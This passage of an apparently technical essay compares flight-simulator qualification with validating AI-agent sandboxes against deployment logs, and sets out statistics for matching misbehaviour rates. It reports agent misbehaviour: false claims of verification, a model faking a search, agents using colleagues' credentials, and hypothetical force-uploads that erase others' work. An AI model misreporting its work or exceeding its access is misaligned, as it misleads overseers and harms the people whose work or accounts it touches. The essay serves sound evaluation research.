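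A simulator's warnings before a stall must be specific to the aircraft type, but from the stall to the recovery its handling only has to be "exemplar", meaning close enough to the type for pilots to meet the training objectives. An expert can judge reasonably well whether the simulator gives the right cues and whether the right recovery works in it, but one pilot's memory of a few stalls is much weaker evidence of how fast a particular aeroplane will roll.

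### The simulator exercise behind flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587, an Airbus A300-600, took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew into its wake. For about seven seconds, the first officer repeatedly pushed the rudder pedals fully one way and then the other, which swung the aeroplane further and further sideways until the tail fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), found that the fin had met its design requirements. It broke under about twice the maximum load expected in service.

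The investigators also examined a simulator exercise from the airline's upset-recovery programme. The instructor told pilots that they were following a heavy jet. The simulator then rolled about 10 degrees one way and past 90 degrees the other. Unknown to the pilots, the software disabled the roll controls and rudder to make sure it rolled that far. It restored them over 1.3 seconds once the bank reached 50 degrees or ten seconds had passed.

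The NTSB had six pilots try the exercise with different recovery methods, ranging from a partial turn of the control wheel without rudder to full wheel with full rudder. In the second to fifth runs, the average maximum bank was between 104 and 107 degrees whichever method they used. Pilots could therefore learn to apply full rudder at once without discovering what it would do to a real aeroplane. The scenario was also unrealistic. In the available reports of large airliners meeting wake turbulence between 1988 and 1999, pilots usually estimated a bank of 30 degrees or less, and never more than 60.

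Manufacturers had provided no flight-test data for such attitudes, so the FAA could not check that simulators reproduced them correctly. At the time, it set no aerodynamic limits on a simulator's qualification, and left airlines to check that their simulators could support these exercises. American's manager of simulation engineering said that engineers had monitored angle of attack and sideslip, and that the manoeuvres had stayed within the range of valid data. This may be true, since an aircraft can bank steeply without unusual airflow. But Airbus's chief test pilot had warned in 1997 that simulators were "particularly inaccurate for large sideslip angles", which heavy use of the rudder can produce.

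The investigators also measured an error in the simulator's rudder pedals. At 240 knots, the aircraft's pedals should have stopped at 7.9 degrees of travel, but full inputs in the simulator reached between 10.3 and 18.9 degrees. The NTSB attributed the difference to software that made the simulated control cables stretch too easily.

The NTSB concluded that the exercise "could have" given the first officer an exaggerated idea of wake turbulence and encouraged him to respond aggressively. It also blamed his existing tendency to overreact, pilots' poor understanding of the rudder at high speed, and the A300-600's sensitive pedals. It did not list the simulator's pedal error among these factors.

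The accident shows that a scenario can make a qualified simulator misleading. It does not show that the qualification tolerances were too loose or that the aerodynamic model was wrong inside its envelope. The FAA had done its annual evaluation of the airline's A300 simulator about two months before the crash. Ordinary objective tests check how the simulated aircraft responds to its controls, but this exercise switched the controls off. An AI sandbox could have the same fault if its tools matched the real ones but a scripted emergency made every safe action fail.

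### The trim wheel of the 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The emergency procedure was to cut power to the motor MCAS used and turn a wheel in the cockpit by hand to rebalance the aeroplane. At high speed, air pressure on the tail can make this wheel very hard to turn.

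While developing a fix for MCAS, Boeing used a simulator to re-create the actions of the pilots on the second flight, according to The New York Times' *Boeing 737 Max Simulators Are in High Demand. They Are Flawed* (2019). Boeing then acknowledged that it had corrected its simulator software. It said the changes would "improve the simulation of force loads on the manual trim wheel" (AFP, 2019). The news report *Boeing acknowledges flaw in 737 MAX simulator software* adds that the old software could not reproduce certain conditions similar to those on the two flights. Boeing did not say when it had first learned of the problem.

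The standard tests could easily miss such a fault. The FAA table's basic tests of the controls set force tolerances for the control column, control wheel, rudder pedals and brakes. For pitch trim, which the manual wheel adjusts, these tests cover the accuracy of the indicator and how fast the trim moves, but not the force needed to turn the wheel by hand. Engineers check the trim's speed on the ground and in the conditions of an abandoned landing, when the aeroplane flies much more slowly than it did in the second crash.

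The FAA later dealt with the wheel directly. Its notice on the return of the 737 MAX, *N 8900.569*, required sponsors to modify their simulators before using them for training and set a minimum version of the simulation software. In separate guidance, the FAA accepted a Boeing bulletin as a way to validate the wheel forces. Sponsors may not use a simulator for this training if its wheel forces are inadequate for the training objectives.

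Boeing's acknowledgement shows that the simulator software for an aircraft already in service could be wrong about a control that pilots needed in an emergency. It is not evidence that any simulator had failed a published tolerance, or that simulator training caused either crash. The accident flight also gave Boeing a new condition to test. Records of AI incidents could help developers in the same way, because they may contain situations that nobody thought to test.

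### Inside the tolerances

Both cases involved conditions that the standard tests did not cover. Gareth Padfield, Mark White, Marilena Pavel and other helicopter researchers have raised the more basic criticism that a simulator can meet its tolerances and still not feel or fly like the aircraft to a pilot. Open-loop tests can miss this because they leave out the pilot's continual corrections, which can magnify a small error.

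A simplified calculation shows how. Suppose a pilot tries to keep the wings level by correcting the bank angle seen a moment earlier:

dφ/dt = −k φ(t − τ),

where φ is the bank angle, k is how strongly the pilot corrects, and τ is the combined delay of pilot and machine. If kτ is greater than about 0.37, the aeroplane overshoots and rocks from side to side. If it is greater than π/2, or about 1.57, the rocking grows.

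If k is 3 per second and the aircraft's total delay is 0.4 seconds, then kτ = 1.2 and each cycle of rocking is about 44% as large as the one before. After three cycles, less than a tenth of the original rocking is left. If the simulator responds a tenth of a second later than the aircraft, kτ rises to 1.5, each cycle is 88% as large as the last, and the rocking takes about 17 cycles to shrink to a tenth of its original size.

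An open-loop test might show only a small error. At a roll rate of 10 degrees per second, a delay of a tenth of a second causes a bank error of 1 degree, which is within the 2 degrees the FAA allows in a crosswind take-off. The separate test of delays might catch this fault, but smaller errors in delay, damping and control strength, each acceptable alone, could add up to a similar effect.

A skilled pilot would probably compensate with gentler corrections, and might soon stop noticing. The pilot could then rate the simulator well while learning habits that do not suit the aircraft. A comparison of control strategies, like the one at the University of Liverpool, could reveal the difference.

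Even if a simulator feels right, its trainees may not fly better afterwards. A transfer-of-training experiment tests this directly. Groups train under different conditions and then perform the same task in the aircraft. Such experiments are expensive, and some tasks are too dangerous to test in flight, so researchers often use a second, more realistic simulator in place of the aircraft. The results then don't establish how well the skills would carry over to a real flight.

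The value of moving platforms has long been debated, and experiments have given mixed results about how much they help. A platform can tilt and jolt, but it cannot reproduce the sustained forces of a steep turn or a dive. During qualification, sponsors are supposed to record the platform's motion in a set of important training manoeuvres, but the FAA sets no tolerance for these recordings. The NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might be better for teaching pilots about upsets because they are less likely to teach something false.

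The current system does not rely on tolerances alone. Pilots also fly the simulator freely, and regulators can restrict what it is used for. For example, if there is too little data on how ice affects an aeroplane, the FAA may limit the icing manoeuvres for which the aeroplane's simulator qualifies. These safeguards help, but pilots can only compare a simulator with conditions they have experienced in flight, and restrictions depend on somebody recognising that a new exercise goes beyond the data. On 27 July 1995, American Airlines asked the FAA to approve training that included recoveries from banks of 90 degrees or more, and the FAA's inspector approved it five days later.

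## Deployment logs as a substitute for flight-test data

Companies keep deployment logs for purposes such as tracing faults and billing customers, so the logs often lack information needed for a comparison with a test environment.

### What a log contains

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) contains 635,886 sessions in which coding agents worked on public projects on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. A typical log includes the developer's request, the agent's written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. These provide the inputs and responses an open-loop test needs, but the starting conditions are less complete. The session record often omits the project's standing instructions to the agent or the discussion that prompted the request, and although these may appear elsewhere in the log, they can be hard to extract. For 25.3% of sessions, there is no record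 of which model was running, so an evaluator cannot run the same model again.

| | Flight-test record | Deployment log |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of situation | Engineers plan each manoeuvre | Users ask for whatever they want |
| Inputs | Control movements over time | Messages and tool calls |
| Responses | Speed, height, angles | Tool results and users' replies |
| Starting conditions | Weight, balance, configuration, weather | Instructions, often incomplete; files and services, often missing |
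| Aim | Stated in the flight-test plan | Inferred from what the user typed |
| Outcome | Recorded to the end of the manoeuvre | Often unknown |

The missing files and services matter most for long sessions. Williams and colleagues note that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change something outside the conversation. If the evaluator restores the wrong version of one file, every later result that depends on it may differ from the log. For their experiments with coding agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees, all from traffic for which they had the full state of the code.

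A log may also leave the outcome unclear. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research group Transluce, describes a user who complained that a link was missing from a web page. The agent published the missing code and requested the page, but the server redirected it to a sign-in screen. The agent then reported that it had verified the link was in the sidebar, although it had never seen the sidebar. The link may well have been there, but the log doesn't show whether it was.

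*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) came closer to recording outcomes by linking coding sessions to the code that developers eventually saved. Of what the agents wrote, 59.4% survived. This is evidence of what developers accepted, though they may have accepted code that did not work. Recovering what they wanted is harder still. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. Some of the corrections supplied information missing from the original request.

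### The action the agent did not take

Even a complete log has a more basic limitation, which is that it contains the consequences of only one course of action.

Suppose a coding agent tries to upload its changes to a shared server. The server rejects the upload because its copy contains changes that the agent's copy lacks. The agent downloads those changes, merges them with its own and uploads the result successfully. A newer agent would instead try to overwrite the server's copy by force. The server might have blocked that command, or it might have accepted it and erased a colleague's work.

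An evaluator now builds two sandboxes, one that blocks forced uploads and one that accepts them. Both reproduce every response in the log, so both pass the open-loop test. But testing the newer agent in each would lead to opposite conclusions about whether it destroys people's work.

More logs help only if some agent took the other action in comparable circumstances. The developer might, for example, find 1,000 sessions in which the server refused an upload. In some of them, only the agent used the branch (a separate line of work within a project), and in the rest, several people shared it.

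| | Sessions | Forced uploads | Forced uploads that destroyed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own branch | 200 | 95 | 0 |
| Shared branch | 800 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 2 |

Overall, 2% of forced uploads did damage, but the old agent was careful and almost always used force where there was nothing to destroy. On shared branches, the rate was 40%. A new agent that forced every upload would destroy work in about 320 of the 1,000 sessions (32%), though this estimate rests on only five cases. If the logs don't record which branches were shared, the developer can't correct the 2% figure.

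Real logs have the same problem. Baumann and colleagues found that 65.0% of the agent's code survived when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 55.9% when the developer and agent shared the writing. The agent may have done better work in the first case, or the developers may have checked it less. Transluce warns against comparing models' rates of misbehaviour in its study because each model ran on a different, non-random set of sessions. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) advise against making causal claims from logs without an experiment or something close to one.

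A test pilot can fly the other manoeuvre. The AI equivalent would be to try the forced upload on a disposable copy of the real server and record what happens. A planned test like this would probably be the best way to fill this kind of gap, but it requires a faithful copy of the server.

### Whose sessions the logs describe

A claim based on logs applies to the people and uses that the logs cover. For their main forecasts, Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took these only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out:

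- Temporary Chats, a separate ChatGPT mode
- conversations by OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies' software uses the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with attached files, which their software could not yet process

They also studied only the "Thinking" models, which reason before answering. The rates therefore describe people who used these models in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, attached no files and allowed OpenAI to use their data. They exclude people who upload a contract for checking and companies whose software sends the model thousands of requests a day. The separate experiments with coding agents cover OpenAI's employees, who aren't typical customers. A bank that wanted to qualify a sandbox for its customer-service agent would not find its own customers in either set.

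Whether a session is recorded can also depend on how it ended. The SWE-chat collection includes only developers who installed a particular logging tool, and it loses a session if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100, as rated by a language model. The share of abandoned sessions can't be determined from the logs. Baumann and colleagues calculated that, if each abandoned session scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9 if such sessions made up 10% of the true total and to 51.2 if they made up 30%.

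Richards and colleagues avoided this bias by collecting GitHub sessions whether or not they succeeded, without asking developers to opt in. But their collection covers only public projects with at least ten GitHub stars, and GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs.

### Consent and the removal of personal details

People who agree to share their conversations may use AI differently from those who refuse. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study to OpenAI's paper, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) expected volunteers' conversations to under-represent sensitive uses. This bias is a problem for a safety test, which needs to cover conversations that users might well prefer to keep private, such as those about suicide or a crime.

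Privacy also requires altering the record, which the FAA forbids for flight-test data. Baumann and colleagues ran one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another to remove passwords and access keys. For many purposes this does little harm, but some tests depend on the removed details. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) test whether an agent whose own login fails will use a colleague's working credentials from a nearby file. An evaluator working from a log stripped of credentials has to invent them for this test.

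Heavier redaction can make a log useless as reference data. Richards and colleagues describe TraceLab, a set of conversations from 43 developers. Its publishers removed the prompts, the tool inputs and the agents' output. Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million conversations with coding agents but released only aggregate figures. An evaluator can use such data to see how busy an agent is, but can't feed them into a sandbox.

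### Testing a public replacement for private logs

Like an AI developer, an aircraft manufacturer owns most of the best data about its product, but the FAA can inspect the data behind a simulator, and Part 60 also accepts flight tests by others. Outside evaluators can't record strangers' conversations with ChatGPT, though they can log their own staff's work, as the UK AI Security Institute has done with Claude Code. Those logs describe only another narrow group of users. Williams and colleagues accept that only developers have access to the strongest evidence, and tested how much accuracy outsiders lose by using public conversations instead.

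Their substitute was WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators had offered free access to two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to people who agreed to have their anonymised chats released. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 random conversations for each of three newer models, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and had the model write a new final response to each conversation. A language model then checked the responses for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use after each model's release.

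The error measure was *symmetric multiplicative error*, the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller, so 2 means the forecast was double or half the true rate. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. If the true rate were 10 cases per 100,000 responses, an error of 2.44 would mean a forecast of about 24 or 4, and an error of 1.75 would mean about 18 or 6.

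WildChat was worse at ranking models. It correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A customer using it to choose between two models would still choose wrongly more than a third of the time.

Outsiders are also handicapped because developers generally withhold the model's full reasoning. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the grading without that reasoning for the categories that involve misalignment, such as lying about tool results. The average error rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll, who added two older models, found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled in the concealed-uncertainty category, which makes sense because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

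These results are encouraging for ordinary chat, given that the conversations were two to three years old, but much less so for agents. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agent-like work, errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. A few extreme cases probably account for most of that difference, since these six are among the eight misalignment categories whose average error was only 3.6. But WildChat is still a poor match for long tasks with tools. About 67% of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting.

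Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies. A ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, put 11 of those models in almost the same order. This agreement doesn't show whether either test matches the other companies' private logs.

### Public logs of agents at work

Outside evaluators now have better data on agents than WildChat. By September 2026, SWE-chat had almost 18,000 sessions with two million tool calls, and AgentLogs had over 28 million tool calls. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined an earlier version of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with SpecStory. All three datasets cover programming, so they are of little use for evaluating a travel or banking agent. Williams and colleagues also say that public agent logs would need their own comparison with private data, like the one they made for chat.

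Outsiders can already simulate how a recorded session might continue. Lim and Neo cut 100 SWE-chat sessions partway through and had a second language model continue them, writing both the user's messages and the tools' responses. A judge compared a sample of the continuations with other real sessions and preferred the continuations 42% of the time. It preferred the original sessions 43% of the time, so the continuations looked about as real. However, an invented tool result can look real and still differ from what the actual tool would have returned.

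The real part of such a session also carries traces of the model that wrote it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked models to judge whether coding transcripts came from tests or real use. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgements. Replacing up to nine of the last messages did not remove the effect. An evaluator who tests a new model on an old model's logs is therefore also testing how it reacts to the old model's style.

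Comparing a test environment with production also requires logs from the test environment, but many developers of agent tests publish only scores. Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can trust such scores without examining the logs. They studied an airline customer-service test in which agents deal with a simulated customer and a database. Half of its 50 tasks had faults, including contradictory policies, ambiguous instructions to the simulated customer and database errors. Without the faulty tasks, the average rate at which agents succeeded in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so much of the agents' apparent weakness was due to faults in the environment.

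The language models that read logs at scale also make mistakes, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour is much easier than carrying out a long task, and they checked the airline tasks by hand. To protect privacy and trade secrets, they propose that developers anonymise their test logs and give independent evaluators controlled access. If developers did the same with deployment logs, outsiders could repeat the comparison between WildChat and private data, which so far only OpenAI has been able to make for its models.

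## Setting tolerances for behaviour that varies from run to run

A simulator passes the airspeed part of the take-off test if it stays within 3 knots of one recorded flight. Agents vary from run to run, so an evaluator would learn very little from comparing one sandbox session with one logged session in this way. In the earlier example, an agent deletes files without permission in 20 of every 10,000 real sessions and 60 of every 10,000 sandbox sessions. If the evaluator pairs each logged session with one sandbox run, about 99% of the pairs will agree because few sessions of either kind contain a deletion, and the evaluator could easily miss the threefold error.

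The evaluator therefore has to run many sessions and compare how often something happens, or how widely a quantity such as session length varies.

### Comparing two rates

In symbols, the symmetric multiplicative error of two rates r₁ and r₂ is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

The ratio between rates of 20 and 60 deletions per 10,000 sessions is 3. Williams and colleagues use a ratio because they care less about absolute errors than about large multiplicative ones. An error of 10 per 100,000 responses does no harm when the true rate is 300 and the forecast is 310, but when the true rate is 2, a forecast of 12 is six times the true rate.

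The measure ignores the direction of the error. A forecast of 10 against a true rate of 30 scores the same as a forecast of 30 against a true rate of 10, but only the first could lead a developer to release a model that misbehaves more than expected. An evaluator should therefore also report whether the forecast was too high or too low.

The ratio also breaks down when one count is zero. Williams and colleagues avoid this with *Jeffreys smoothing*, which replaces the raw rate K/N with

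(K + ½) / (N + 1),

where K is the number of cases and N the number of responses. Suppose production had 3 cases in 100,000 responses and the sandbox had none in 100,000. The smoothed rates are 3.5 and 0.5 per 100,000, so the error is 7. If the sandbox had instead produced no cases in only 10,000 responses, its smoothed rate would be 5 per 100,000 and the error would fall to 1.4. The sandbox looks like a better match only because the evaluator tested it less, so a factor based on a zero count means little without the sample size.

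For their formal tests, Williams and colleagues used the *binomial negative log-likelihood*, which measures how surprising the observed count is under a forecast rate p:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

Lower scores are better, and on average a forecaster scores best by giving the true rate. Suppose there are 20 cases in 100,000 responses. Before the division by N, a forecast of 20 per 100,000 scores 190.3, a forecast of 10 scores 194.2 and a forecast of 40 scores 196.5. The last two are both wrong by a factor of two, but the overestimate gets a worse score, which is the opposite of what someone mainly worried about underestimates would want.

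Common behaviours also dominate this score. In the GPT-5.4 forecasts, it penalises a 2.5-fold underestimate of fabricated facts more than a 21-fold underestimate of a much rarer behaviour, in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The score is useful for choosing between forecasting methods, but it does not show whether the better one is good enough.

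### Comparing whole distributions

Some faults do not show up in a rate or an average. Suppose four production sessions used 2, 4, 6 and 28 tool calls, and four sandbox sessions used 9, 10, 10 and 11. Both sets average 10, but the sandbox has no short sessions and no very long ones.

Engineers who validate simulations can measure this difference with the *area validation metric*. For each value x, let F(x) be the share of sessions with a value of x or less. Plotting F for production and for the sandbox gives two rising curves, and the metric is the area between them:

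∫ |F_real(x) − F_sim(x)| dx.

*Uncertainty Quantification in Case of Imperfect Models* (2020) describes how to calculate the area from two samples. If the samples are the same size, it can be calculated more simply by sorting both, pairing their values in order and averaging the gaps. Here the gaps are 7, 6, 4 and 17, so the area is 8.5 tool calls. The result is easy to interpret because it is in the same units as the quantity being compared.

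Deciding how large an area is acceptable is harder. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) describes the lack of a clear threshold as a disadvantage of the method. Even two samples from the same environment will have some area between them by chance. To get a baseline, an evaluator could split the production log at random into two halves and measure the area between them.

*Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (2023) repeats an objection that noisier measurements of the real system can improve the result by bringing its curve closer to the simulation's. For example, if sandbox sessions vary too much in length, an inaccurate log of real session lengths might match them better than an accurate one.

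### Why "no significant difference" does not show a match

A common way to compare two samples is to assume they don't differ and check whether the data contradict this. Robinson and Froese (2004) point out in *Model validation using equivalence tests* that if the lack of a contradiction counts as a match, a model is more likely to pass when the test is weak. For example, an evaluator who runs the sandbox 50 times will rarely find a significant difference in how often a rare behaviour occurs, even if the sandbox is a poor match for the real world.

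Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests AI models on puzzles in English and Korean, found detectable differences between the two languages for four models. None exceeded 4.8 percentage points, well within the benchmark's tolerance of 10.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the environment is unacceptable, for instance that its rate is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, unless the evaluator has enough data to reject that assumption. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rate that is too high and the other a rate that is too low. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains that this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance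 of error.

For rare events, the interval for the ratio of two rates is approximately

ln(r₁/r₂) ± 1.645 × √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂)

on a logarithmic scale, where K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of cases. The invented examples below assume equal numbers of responses on both sides and a tolerance of 1.5, so the ratio must lie between 0.67 and 1.5.

| Cases in production / sandbox | Ratio, sandbox to production | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Match shown? |
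|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 1.0 | 0.72–1.39 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 / 1,150 | 1.15 | 1.07–1.23 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 / 5 | 1.0 | 0.35–2.83 | No | No |
| 50 / 150 | 3.0 | 2.29–3.92 | Yes | No |

With 5 cases on each side, the sandbox could be wrong by a factor of more than two even though the observed rates are identical. The conventional test gives the same result for 5 cases per side as for 50.

### How much data a match needs

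Suppose an evaluator wants to show that two rates near 10 per 100,000 agree within a factor of 1.5. Even if the observed rates turn out identical, the interval must be narrow enough to fit inside the tolerance:

1.645 × √(2/K) ≤ ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

This gives K ≥ 33. At 10 cases per 100,000, the evaluator needs about 330,000 responses from production and another 330,000 from the sandbox.

That is the minimum, and an evaluator who planned for it would usually fail, because two equally good samples seldom contain exactly the same number of cases. Lakens gives a formula for the sample size that provides a chosen chance of success. Applied to the logarithm of the ratio, it gives these figures:

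| Tolerance | Cases per side if observed rates are identical | Cases per side for an 80% chance of passing if true rates are identical | Responses per side for that 80% chance, at 10 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 12 | 36 | 360,000 |
| Factor of 1.5 | 33 | 105 | 1,050,000 |
| Factor of 1.2 | 163 | 516 | 5,160,000 |

OpenAI's largest production sample, for GPT-5.4, had about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 conversations would appear in about 70 of them. Even if a sandbox reproduced that rate exactly, a sandbox sample of the same size would have only about a 55% chance of demonstrating that the two rates agree within a factor of 1.5.

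The more behaviours an evaluator tests, the more likely a perfect environment is to fail at least one. If it has an 80% chance of passing on each of 20 independent behaviours, it will pass on all 20 only about 1% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the evaluator would need about 213 recorded cases and as many test cases for each behaviour. These figures also assume that responses are independent. If many come from the same few users or projects, the evaluator will need more cases.

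Small tests often reveal little about how frequently rare behaviour occurs. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures. Zero failures in 2,000 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate up to about 150 per 100,000 runs.

An evaluator can save effort by sampling risky sessions more heavily. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the image-sharing site Pinterest does this to estimate how often users see forbidden content. A program gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to be sampled. To correct for this, an item that was ten times as likely to be chosen counts a tenth as much in the estimate. Williams and colleagues suggest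 a similar method for rare AI failures. This kind of sampling works well only if the risk score is good at picking out the sessions where failures happen.

### Behaviour that is not on the list

The methods so far compare behaviours the evaluator already knows about. A new model may also misbehave in a way nobody has defined. Williams and colleagues calculated how common such a behaviour would have to be for their audit of production conversations to find it.

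They assumed that the audit would recognise any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 sampled items. They also assumed that there were at most 10 new types, and allowed a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold. Dividing the 5% among 10 types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold is therefore the rate θ at which

P[Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10] = 0.005.

A behaviour expected to occur 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. The detection threshold is therefore 20 cases in 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000.

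Even if everything works as assumed, a lot of misbehaviour can fall below the threshold. If a behaviour occurs at a rate just under it, a service that gives 100 million responses a day could produce almost 2,900 cases daily.

The weakest assumption is that the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least 10 times. If it detected only a random half of the cases, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it could not detect a behaviour at all, perhaps because the model's written reasoning concealed it, more data would not help. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is that it would have found the calculator behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it concerns one relatively common behaviour.

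### Errors made by the grader

Nobody can read 700,000 conversations, so a language model usually decides which ones contain misbehaviour. The rates on both sides of the comparison are therefore rates of what this *grader* flags. If the true rate is θ, the grader catches a share s of real cases, and it wrongly flags a share f of innocent ones, then

measured rate = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Dobi and colleagues show why false alarms matter most when misbehaviour is rare. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the items it flags broke no rule. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a report on graders for an AI product used in schools, also found that false alarms outnumber real failures even when the false-alarm rate is as low as 1%.

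Using the same grader on both sides does not remove this problem. Suppose the true rates are 10 per 100,000 in production and 30 in the sandbox, and the grader catches 90% of real cases:

| False alarms per 100,000 innocent responses | Measured in production | Measured in sandbox | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 27 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 19 | 37 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 109 | 127 | 1.2 |

Missed cases don't change the ratio of the two rates if the grader misses the same share on both sides, but false alarms add the same amount to both rates and pull the ratio towards 1. With 100 false alarms per 100,000 responses and 330,000 responses on each side, this sandbox would pass an equivalence test at a tolerance of 1.5, even though its true rate is three times what it should be.

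OpenAI's graders must have had a much lower false-alarm rate than that on some behaviours. They flagged unsafe help with self-harm in only 3.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, and a grader's false-alarm rate can't be much higher than the share of responses it flags. But we can't tell from this how many of the flagged responses actually gave unsafe help.

The standard correction is to solve the equation for the true rate:

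θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this method for model graders, with s and f estimated from examples that humans have labelled. For rare behaviour, the method needs an extremely accurate estimate of f. In the last row of the table, the correct value of f, 100, gives a production rate of 10 per 100,000, but an estimate of 95 would give 15.6 and one of 105 would give 4.4. To estimate f that accurately, humans would have to label about 400,000 responses that don't show the behaviour. It takes less labelling to have people check every flagged response from both the test environment and production, and discard the false alarms.

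The grader's errors may also differ between the sandbox and production, for instance if invented tool results confuse it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied the same problem in comparisons between two models. It scored a grader by adding the share of correct answers it accepts to the share of wrong answers it rejects, then subtracting 1, so a perfect grader scores 1 and a useless one 0. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Applying one model's error rates to both led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse on these questions. An evaluator should therefore check the grader against human labels separately in each environment.

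Missed cases can also make the sandbox falsely appear to match production. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 100 test conversations, its automatic quality gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the grading model described a suspected bug in 125, but only crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks triggered the gate. A gate like this would report zero failures in both production and the sandbox, even if their true failure rates differed, and no formula could recover those rates from the zeros.

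### Choosing the tolerance

No regulator or standards body appears to have published tolerances for AI agents' test environments, and researchers who discuss the question mostly avoid numbers. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), for example, requires that repeated runs with a simulated user "should not materially move" the results. In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) propose five levels of evidence for AI-generated driving simulators. The highest level requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes, but they do not say how strong that correlation must be.

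The closest thing to a published tolerance is Caban's (2026) proposal in *Measurement Without Validity*. Evaluators would run at least 50 matched tasks with both simulated and real users, then compare the agent's success rates using the *intraclass correlation*, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Caban proposes a minimum of 0.70 and acknowledges that this is a round number just above a convention for human coders.

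The correlation depends on how much the tasks differ from one another, as well as on how closely the simulator matches reality. Suppose random errors in the measured success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the tasks' true success rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, the correlation is about 0.8 and the simulator passes, but if that standard deviation is only 15 points, the correlation falls to 0.5 and the same simulator fails. The correlation is also a poor measure of rare misbehaviour, because nearly every task would have a rate close to zero in both the simulator and the real-world record.

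Without a standard to follow, an evaluator can base the tolerance on the decision the test will inform. Suppose a developer will release a model only if it misbehaves in fewer than 20 of every 100,000 responses, and it misbehaves in 12 per 100,000 in the sandbox. If the sandbox is known to be accurate within a factor of 1.5, the true rate is at most 18 (ignoring chance in the new measurement), and the developer can release the model. If the sandbox is accurate only within a factor of 2, the true rate could be 24. If the sandbox rate had been 2, even accuracy within a factor of 5 would have been enough. Only underestimates matter for this decision, so the evaluator needs just one of the two one-sided tests. For a tolerance of 1.5 and an 80% chance of passing, this reduces the number of cases needed from 105 to 76 per side.

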